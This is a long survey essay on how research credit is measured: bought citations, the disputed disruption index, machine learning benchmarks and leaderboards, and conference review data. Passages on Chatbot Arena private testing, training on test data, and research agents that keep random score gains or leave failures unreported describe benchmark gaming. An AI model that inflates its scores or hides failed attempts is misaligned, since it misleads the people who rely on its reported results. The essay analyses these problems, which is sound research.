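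Unlike padding, a bought citation need not involve any research. Excluding self-citations doesn't remove bought ones, since the buyer is not an author of the citing paper. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a warning sign, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. One suspicious author was cited exactly 45 times by each of 45 papers, all in one year. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, but papers that cite them this heavily supply only a small share of their total citations, so it helps to check that share as well. The test works best against people who buy many citations. On their own, the 50 citations in the experiment would give a score of only 5, while about one scientist in a hundred reaches 12 without necessarily having done anything wrong.

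Databases that select the journals they cover offer better, but incomplete, protection against manipulation. When Ibrahim and colleagues checked Scopus, a selective database, the five most suspicious authors lost 96% of their peak-year citations, compared with 43% for similar scientists. But the company that sold the citations said Scopus covered 14 of its 22 journals. Anyone who trains a language model on citation counts faces the same problem, because bought citations look like any others in the data.

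### The case for keeping citation counts

The best argument for citation counts is that they carry some information in almost every field. Thelwall and colleagues found no field with a negative correlation, and they argue that critics should object only to using citations for groups that are too small. In chemistry, the average citation count for a small department may be informative. In a field with a weak correlation, only a very large department would have enough papers, and even then the average could be unfair if the field cites one kind of research less than another.

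The alternatives also have faults. National peer review for the 2014 REF cost an estimated £240 million to administer, and Huber and colleagues showed how much an author's name can influence a reviewer. Citations at least come from many people outside the committee. They also leave a public record, which Thomson Reuters used to find the Brazilian cartel, whereas a committee that trades favours in private leaves much less evidence.

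These arguments support using citations to compare large groups or to find papers that a panel may have overlooked, but not to rank individual candidates by a number on Google Scholar. A hiring committee that opened any of the invented scholar's 20 articles would have been far more likely to notice the fraud than one that compared 380 citations with somebody else's 200.

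## The disruption index and the claim of declining disruption

Even without manipulation, a citation count does not show how a paper affected earlier work. A review article that summarizes a field and a theory that overturns it can each receive 500 citations. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, argue that studying an invention's impact without asking how it relates to existing technology gives biased and ambiguous results. They propose looking at what else people cite when they cite the invention. Other researchers applied the idea to scientific papers, and the measure became known as the disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption).

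### How the index works

To score a paper, called the focal paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups and count them:

- *i* papers cite the focal paper but none of its references
- *j* papers cite the focal paper and at least one of its references
- *k* papers cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper

The index is then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

and runs from −1 to 1. The reasoning is that if a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it without them, and if it builds on them, later authors will cite them together. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who published the best-known study using the index in 2023, illustrate this with two papers behind Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced earlier models and scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham used established theorems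 to calculate the structure of electrons, and scores −0.22. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a paper was unimportant.

Suppose 30 later papers cite only the focal paper, 10 cite it along with its references, and 60 cite only its references. Its disruption score is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. If another 100 papers then cite one of the references without citing the focal paper, the score falls to 20/200 = 0.1, even though the citations to the focal paper are the same as before.

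One famous reference can have a much larger effect. If the same paper had also cited a standard statistical method that 5,000 other papers cite, its score would be 20/5,100, or about 0.004. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) argues that the index in effect compares a paper with its most cited reference. A paper with no references has no *j* or *k*, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. This oddity is central to the dispute over whether science has become less disruptive.

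### From patents to a decline in science

Funk and Owen-Smith first used the index on university patents. They found that federal research funding led to inventions more likely to displace existing technology, while closer commercial ties led to ones that consolidated it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the subject, reports that they also found the average US patent had become less disruptive.

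Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans extended the method to 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarizes their finding that teams of three or fewer more often introduced disruptive ideas, while larger teams developed recent and popular ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both, since large teams often take up what small teams discover.

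In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported a long decline in disruption. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six datasets, and counted citations over the five years after publication. They used the Web of Science, a commercial database, for their main analysis of papers. The average disruption score of papers fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average score of patents for drugs and medical inventions fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

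However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant. If a field keeps publishing 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 10,000 to 100,000, its average disruption will fall. Whether this is a problem depends on what the other 99,900 papers contribute. Most people who heard about the study probably heard a simpler message, that science is becoming less disruptive. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) notes that the Trump administration cited the study in a policy paper proposing to restructure American research funding.

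### Records with no references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that the decline mostly reflects improvements in record-keeping. They found that 972,161 of the Web of Science papers scored exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped these papers from the published charts, but Park and colleagues' averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

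To find out why so many papers had the maximum score of 1, Holst and colleagues examined SciSciNet, an open database. It listed no references for 97% of these papers. They checked a random sample of 100 of the papers listed without references against the original documents and found that 93% had references that were missing from the database. The share of papers recorded without references fell over time.

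A fall in the share of records without references could make disruption appear to decline. Suppose that papers with recorded references average 0.02 on the disruption index in every year. If 8% of the records from 1950 lack references and score 1, but only 2% of those from 2010 do, the overall average falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. This 60% drop would come entirely from more complete records.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that SciSciNet is the faulty dataset. It has about three times as many works without references as the Web of Science, partly because Holst and colleagues did not filter out items that seldom cite anything. A fifth of the works that Park and colleagues could match to another database were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of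 the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also object to excluding every paper without references, because some classic papers, including the one that introduced holography, really have none.

This is a good answer to the SciSciNet analysis, though it doesn't explain why removing the papers that scored 1 also had such a large effect in the Web of Science data. But removing them is a blunt test, because it also discards any paper that did have references and made them all obsolete.

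### How much of the decline remains

Park and colleagues then used their critics' methods. When they used SciSciNet's scores and excluded works with no references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied Holst and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for missing references, to the original Web of Science data. Predicted disruptiveness fell by 0.082 for papers and, between 1980 and 2010, by 0.155 for patents. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the difference between the average score of all papers (0.040) and that of Nobel-winning papers (0.131).

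This shows that missing references don't account for the whole decline. But the adjusted drop of 0.082 is about a fifth of the drops of 0.48 and 0.36 that the original study reported for the social and physical sciences. The model also adjusts for several other things, including the number of references, so missing records may not explain the whole difference. Even so, most of the original drop disappears after the adjustments in Park and colleagues' own calculation. They add that a rise of 0.082 would move a middling paper to the 93rd percentile, but this is mainly because the scores are so close together.

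Both groups also compared the real citation network with random ones, in which a computer shuffles which papers cite which but each paper keeps its number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that average disruptiveness fell in the random networks almost exactly as it had in reality, so nobody's choice of references could have caused the fall. Park and colleagues answer that the shuffling leaves *k* nearly unchanged. When they left *k* out of the formula, the real decline remained and the random trend was flat. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a random network hardly any paper that cites the focal paper also cites one of its references. Without *k*, almost every paper therefore scores close to 1, however many references are missing.

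*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, three years after Holst and colleagues submitted the critique. By then its title said only that dataset errors "can partially drive" the decline, but their university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told the university that the earlier study is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, but that the new result does not show it is becoming more so.

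The dispute continues partly because the Web of Science is not open to everyone. Holst says his team reconstructed the original dataset, but Funk told The Economist that the reconstruction was done improperly. Curry and Waltman argue that open data would have let both groups, and anyone else, check. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

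INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 other studies that found declining disruptiveness. Many of them apply versions of the same index to similar records, so they could share its errors. Studies that use no citations, such as those that analyse the wording of papers or the displacement of firms, are better evidence. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. A fault that lowered every score over time would not produce that pattern by itself.

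### Longer reference lists

A complete database would not settle the matter, because authors now cite more papers than they used to. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this growth distorts the index. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) explains that the distortion arises mainly because a paper with more references is more likely to cite a highly cited paper, which raises *k* and pushes the score towards zero. The paper simulates citation networks in which reference lists keep growing, and others in which all journals suddenly cap the length of the lists. In the simulations, the distribution of scores becomes much more stable once the lists stop growing.

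Leaving *k* out does not remove the bias, because longer reference lists also make it more likely that a citing paper cites one of the references. Suppose each paper that cites the focal paper has a 2% chance of also citing any one of its references, independently of the others. If the focal paper has 10 references, 82% of citing papers will cite none of them. The share drops to 45% if it has 40. Without *k*, the score is (i − j)/(i + j), which falls from 0.63 to −0.11.

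Some of the growth in reference lists may come from authors building on more earlier work, as a defender of the index could argue. But authors also add references to satisfy reviewers, or because search engines have made papers easier to find, and the index gives the same result whatever the reason.

The correction can change conclusions. In a 2024 draft of the same paper, Petersen and colleagues found that teams of twenty scored 0.247 lower than single authors before adjusting for other factors, but 0.044 higher after adjusting for the length of reference lists and the number of citations. The longer reference lists in large teams' papers may therefore explain much of the result about small teams. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues also found disruptiveness may have increased rather than declined between 2005 and 2015.

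The average disruptiveness of patents can fall even while the number of breakthroughs rises. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that highly disruptive patents have become more numerous since 1980, particularly in information technology.

Researchers have to choose among many versions of the index, including one that gives extra weight to highly cited papers. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several versions seem equally defensible at first sight but may give different answers. Nobody can say which is most accurate without knowing which citations reflect a real intellectual debt.

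### Checks against prizes and experts

The case that the index measures something real rests on comparisons with prizes, known milestones and expert opinion. Nobel-winning papers score higher than average papers, as shown above. Park and colleagues also report that 37 landmark patents granted since 1980 average 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents. Their 2023 study cited earlier work in which scores correlated with experts' assessments.

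These checks show that the index is not pure noise, but they are less useful for judging a single paper, because averages hide cases like Kohn and Sham's. The comparison with Nobel papers is also weak because many prize-winning papers are old, while most papers in a database are recent. Older papers tend to score higher, partly because their reference lists are shorter or missing. A fair comparison would match each prize-winning paper with ordinary papers from the same field and year.

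The index also assumes that breakthroughs break with earlier work, but many don't. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites research which found that most breakthroughs answer a question scientists were already asking and fit the existing literature. The discovery of TRF's structure was a breakthrough of this kind, since endocrinologists had been looking for the structure for years.

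Prizes and expert opinion are themselves forms of credit. A measure that agrees with them may track significance, or it may track whatever made the community notice the work. Lists of Nobel-winning work leave out papers that the community overlooked, so checking the disruption index against these lists can't show whether it would give a significant but overlooked paper a high score.

### Simultaneous discoveries

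The original index performs worst on the multiple discoveries that interested Merton. Suppose teams A and B make the same discovery, and B's paper appears slightly later and cites A's. Over the next five years, 100 papers cite both, and nobody cites the older work on which the teams relied. All 100 count towards *i* for A, because B's paper is not among A's references, so A scores close to 1. All 100 count towards *j* for B, because they also cite A's paper, which is among B's references, so B scores −1. If each paper cites the other, both score −1, and the index treats them as routine additions to earlier work even though their discovery replaced it.

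This could easily lower the scores of second teams in the Protein Data Bank. If the Leiden crystallographers cited Irvine's paper when they compared the two structures, as one would expect, every later author who cited both that paper and Leiden's lowered Leiden's score.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) proposes a different measure to handle such cases. It uses a neural embedding, a machine learning method that gives each item a position in a space with many dimensions. According to Physics World, each paper gets two positions, one for the research it builds on and one for the research it inspires. The paper's score is the distance between them, which is large when the paper takes its field in a new direction. Kim and colleagues calculated positions for 55 million papers published between 1893 and 2019.

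The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* notes that small changes in citations can make the original index unstable. The embedding method also counts indirect links, such as a paper that cites a paper that cites the focal paper, so one citation between rivals matters much less. The embedding also helps find simultaneous discoveries. Two papers that made the same discovery inspire much the same later research, so their second positions are close together even if one cites the other. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure reliably identifies Nobel-winning papers.

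The new measure fixes a serious flaw, but it is harder to check. Anyone with a list of citations can recalculate the original index by hand and see why a paper scored as it did, whereas an embedding depends on millions of learned numbers. The new measure also depends on citations, as the original did. In 1890 biologists had done little with Mendel's work on peas, so its position in an embedding, if based on the research it had inspired, would have reflected that neglect.

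### Replacing an idea or replacing a reference

The index directly measures whether later authors cite a paper in place of its references. Making the older work obsolete is one way to achieve this, but *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) emphasizes that the calculation contains no information about why later authors left the references out. They may have found one paper more convenient to cite. For example, authors who wanted to use TRF cited the final papers on its structure and not the purification work behind them. That habit would tend to make the final papers look disruptive, although they completed the earlier work and did not overthrow it. Even a review article can gain in this way if readers cite it instead of the thirty papers it summarizes, although one reason for wanting an alternative to citation counts was to distinguish reviews from new theories.

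Larrègue and Gingras re-examined the data from a 2026 article in *Science* that used the index to compare countries. In that article, Cui and colleagues argued that scientists become less disruptive as they age and that countries with younger scientists produce more disruptive work. They discussed China and India, where 26.9% and 34.3% of papers had positive scores, but did not mention the countries with the highest shares in their data, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 2,608 authors each, while the ten with the lowest averaged 40,348.

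Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, or may replace internationally known references with local ones. The share of positive scores is an especially crude way to use the index, since a paper with only three relevant later papers can count as disruptive. So the comparison is stronger evidence against using the index to rank countries than against using it to study highly cited papers in one field. But explaining why the index should work for China and fail for Iraq requires knowledge of the two countries' science that doesn't come from the index.

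Status can affect the results too. *Senior Scientists' Disruptive Results Last Longer* (Wang, 2026) reports on a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years. The researchers counted a paper as persistently disruptive if it displaced earlier work and later papers did not displace it. The chance of producing such a paper rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after forty years, even though the chance of producing a highly disruptive one fell. One explanation the researchers offer is that senior scientists attract citations, press coverage and funding more easily, which is a form of the Matthew effect. Sam Arts of KU Leuven warned that a paper's survival in the citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas.

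The index therefore depends on the community's citing habits, including some that barely affect a citation count, such as how many references authors list and whether they cite an original source or a later summary. If universities began to reward high scores, authors would have a reason to leave out the famous paper they had relied on most, whereas authors who want more citations have a reason to pad their reference lists with their own papers and those of friends.

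## Benchmark records as credit in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can win credit for a benchmark record before anyone has cited them. A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, used to compare systems, and the best score so far is called the state of the art. Koch and Peterson's history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), draws on interviews, archives and publication counts. It reports that a state-of-the-art result gradually became nearly required for publication at the leading conferences. Such a record is also a claim to priority, and anyone can look up who holds it.

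### How one score settles an argument

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: something to predict, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In a benchmark of handwritten digits, researchers train their programs on labelled images, run them on the test images and report the share the programs got right. Contest organizers usually withhold the test answers so that nobody can win by memorizing them. Judges don't have to agree on which method is more original, or even understand how the winner works.

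According to Koch and Peterson, the American military research agency DARPA introduced this system because it wanted evidence that its money was producing results. Speech recognition had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that the teams had not seen before. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

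The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. The two contests largely settled a years-long debate over which approach was better.

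### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her students assembled and released in 2009. In the contest based on it, a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed, out of 1,000 categories. ImageNet's official results for 2012 give these error rates for the best entries of the leading teams:

| Team | Error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | 15.3% |
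| Toronto, with the supplied images only | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The fairest comparison uses Toronto's second entry, which used no extra images. It beat Tokyo by 9.8 percentage points, about twelve times Tokyo's lead over Oxford. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had built a neural network, later named AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it for about a week on two graphics processors.

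The credit came quickly. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. By March 2025 the AlexNet paper had more than 172,000 citations, and the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* reports that *Nature* ranked it the eighth most cited paper of the century. Google bought the three researchers' company in March 2013. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* puts the price at $44 million, for a firm with no product and no other employees. That year Facebook also hired Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, to start its AI laboratory.

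Similar networks preceded AlexNet. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to one LeCun published in 1989, only far larger. DanNet, a Swiss laboratory's network that also ran on graphics processors, had won four image recognition contests in 2011. Hsu explains that those contests used smaller datasets and did not change the field's direction. Most of the credit therefore went to the team that set a record on the test other researchers found convincing, rather than to whoever had the idea first.

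The contest also helped neural networks get a fair hearing when they were unfashionable. Reviewers who disliked them could reject papers about them, but a ten-point lead was hard to explain away. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around neural networks and suggests that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept them.

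In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been publishing at top machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers but had less citation impact after 2012. Scientists who had already been successful adapted more slowly. Because the study measured impact by citations, it shows that older methods lost credit but doesn't show that the work was less significant.

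### Rankings that hold up on new data

A benchmark score is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on the researcher's reputation. But thousands of researchers tune their systems against the same test set, so their scores might reflect the quirks of its images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, using the original image sources and labelling procedures. They then ran a decade's worth of existing models on the new images. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

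If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost less. On ImageNet, with one guess per image, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

By this formula, models that scored 60% and 80% on the old images would score 46.4% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the gap widens slightly. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

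In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that, in general, model rankings replicate even though scores do not. He gives the example of ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy images from the web to make it as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

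This is good evidence that the leading method really was better at recognizing images, but not that recognizing those images mattered. Hardt recalls companies competing fiercely over who could best tell a Blenheim Spaniel from a Welsh Springer. Somebody has to decide beforehand that a task deserves a benchmark. DARPA did this at first, and Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks the field uses.

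### Faster progress with fewer methods

Koch and Peterson attribute much of the speed of AI research to benchmarks. Researchers could see at once whether a change had worked, and newcomers could join the field without first mastering a theory. Small gains counted as steady progress and large jumps signalled major innovations, so researchers did not have to wait years for colleagues to judge their work.

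They also argue that benchmarks narrowed the field. In the 1990s and 2000s several families of methods competed, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. They were similarly accurate, but some were easier to explain and others came with mathematical guarantees. From 2013, research on neural networks grew very rapidly, while the amount of work on the other families stayed flat even though the field as a whole was growing fast. If only a record earns a good publication, the safest plan is to start from the current record holder and improve it slightly. Papers also used to include a "learning curve" more often. This graph of accuracy against the number of training examples made methods that needed little data look good, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it.

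Benchmarks were only one reason the field narrowed towards neural networks. These also improved with more data and faster chips, and large companies had plenty of both. The field may not have narrowed too much, since Strevens's planner would also move most people to a method that works far better than the rest. In 2017 two prizewinning researchers complained that the field had become "alchemy". LeCun replied that avoiding methods that work because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His reply is a fair defence of using neural networks but a weaker defence of rewarding only accuracy, since a hospital may prefer a slightly less accurate method whose reasons a doctor can check.

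### Gains from tuning and chance

A new method can also set a record without being better. Researchers adjust the settings of most methods by trial and error, and they usually try harder with their own method than with the baseline, the older method they compare it with. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and 5 for the baseline and reports the best score of each, the new method will on average appear about half a point better. Giving both methods the same number of trials removes this advantage.

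Baselines can be weak without any intent to deceive. Recht and colleagues wrote their own version of the best method from before neural networks because they could find no public program that matched the published results. By the contest's five-guess measure, their version was 17% less accurate than the 2012 original. They disclosed this and used their version only to study overall trends, but anyone who claimed an improvement over such a baseline would have greatly exaggerated it.

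Chance also affects benchmark scores. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program give different scores. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should reward ideas instead of small gains on leaderboards, cites research showing that this variation can be larger than reported improvements. It also cites evidence that which model wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the stable rankings that Hardt describes, unless large differences between models carry over to new data and small ones often don't. A lead of 0.3 points may be entirely due to chance, though AlexNet's lead was far too large for that.

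### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

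*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of 27 scores is probably too high, even if all 27 versions are equally good.

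Singh and colleagues checked this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is noise. They also object that Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing added as much as 100 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from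 twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote.

LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect. The margins of error in the experiment were roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would at first score about 20 points too high, not 100. But calling the difference noise does not answer the criticism, because a company that picks its highest score is exploiting noise. A bias of 10 or 20 points is enough to move a model past several competitors, and companies announce their rank on the day of release, before the new votes come in.

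The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew such tests were possible. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions. Publishing every score would be the better remedy because readers could see how many attempts a record took.

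### Practising for the test

Companies with more models on the Arena also collect more of its visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would respond. The result still clearly shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much in general.

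The problem extends beyond the Arena, because the web pages used to train language models may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has prepared more. He recommends briefly training every model on the same examples before the test. This would make the ranking fairer, but it requires access to the models, which their owners may not give.

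Hardt also warns that rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks, because adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones. In September 2026 two respected indices disagreed about which model was best. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index of the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Reported scores can also differ on a single benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, reports 62.7% with its standard software for running models.

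### Records that expire

ImageNet supported competition for nearly a decade, but recent benchmarks do not last nearly as long. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Once every strong model scores close to 100%, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer rank them.

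Individual records can last only days. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model was on top a day later. Unlike a citation count, which never falls, a record is worth little once somebody beats it. AlexNet came close to last among the models that Recht and colleagues tested, yet people still cite it because later researchers built on its method.

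Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark is 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". Because they fixed the list in advance, their results also include the failures, which AGMAI had asked companies to disclose.

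### Research agents with a score as their goal

In this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra works as a research agent, a system that carries out research by itself, and its goal is a score. That goal served mathematics well on the two problems it solved, since each solution is a new theorem. But every problem counts the same, so the score doesn't measure how significant the theorems are. Bloom judged that when he chose the problems. The agent also gets no credit for partial progress on the other 66, such as proving a special case or showing why a natural approach fails. A proof that no human can follow gets as much credit as one that explains why the theorem is true.

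An agent can do machine learning research by repeatedly changing a program, training it and keeping the change if the benchmark score goes up. Selection by luck is a bigger problem here because an agent can try far more changes than a person. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 0.3 points on a test of 10,000 images. If an agent tries 1,000 changes that make no real difference, and the errors are independent, the best will appear to be almost a full point better. The real figure would be lower because models that share a test set tend to make some of the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues found little sign of selection by luck in a decade of human research, but that is limited reassurance about agents that run many more experiments. A second test set that the agent has no access to would expose most false gains.

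A second test set would not help with contributions that raise no score, such as ImageNet. When Li began the project, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, people doubted that so many images would help the algorithms of the day, and the dataset attracted little attention for its first couple of years. An agent rewarded for records on the benchmarks of 2008 would have had no reason to spend years labelling photographs. People also undervalue this work. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) notes that AI researchers give data work less prestige than modelling or theory.

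Theory and explanation have the same disadvantage. Koch and Peterson quote Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind today's language models, who ended a paper by attributing the success of several new designs to "divine benevolence". Explaining that success would not have raised their scores. An agent that finds that a popular technique does nothing sets no record either, and unless it reports the failure, the next agent will spend money repeating the experiment. Recht and colleagues' study set no records, since every model did worse on the new images, but it showed researchers how far they could trust the old rankings.

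Developers could reward some of this work by scoring an agent on how much its dataset improves other people's models, or on whether its explanation predicts the results of new experiments. They would first have to decide which datasets and explanations are worth having. *Position* would make the idea the unit of credit, which would cover theory and explanation better than any leaderboard does. But somebody would have to judge the ideas, and reviewers' scores may depend on the author's name, as they did for Smith and Inoua.

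## Language models trained to match conference reviewers

Review scores cover more kinds of work than a leaderboard does, because a reviewer can give a high score to a theorem, a dataset or an explanation that sets no record. Machine learning also has an unusually complete public archive of these scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews, scores and decisions, including those for rejected papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, call ICLR the only major machine learning conference that releases all of its decisions. Developers use this archive to train and test model reviewers (language models that read a paper and write a review with scores), and to check models that they trained on citations.

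### The record on OpenReview

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and their 134,912 reviews. The conference accepted 11,213 of the papers and rejected 17,426, and the authors withdrew the rest. A paper typically had four reviewers. An area chair, a more senior researcher, then made the decision, but the reviewers' scores closely predicted it. Huang fitted a formula that uses the average and spread of a paper's scores, and it ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 93% of the time.

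Anyone who trains a model on these scores has to clean them first, because ICLR has changed its scale several times. Reviewers first used a ten-point scale. In 2020 they could choose only 1, 3, 6 or 8, and since 2022 they have chosen from six values. OpenReview also keeps only the final scores. Reviewers settle these after reading the authors' replies and one another's opinions, so some of their agreement is due to conformity.

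A single score also combines several judgements. In 2014 another leading conference, NeurIPS, told reviewers to consider technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and then rate the paper with one number. A model trained on that number can't separate the effect of significance from that of the other three criteria.

### Two committees for the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The committees agreed on accepting 22 papers and rejecting 101, but disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on roughly 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

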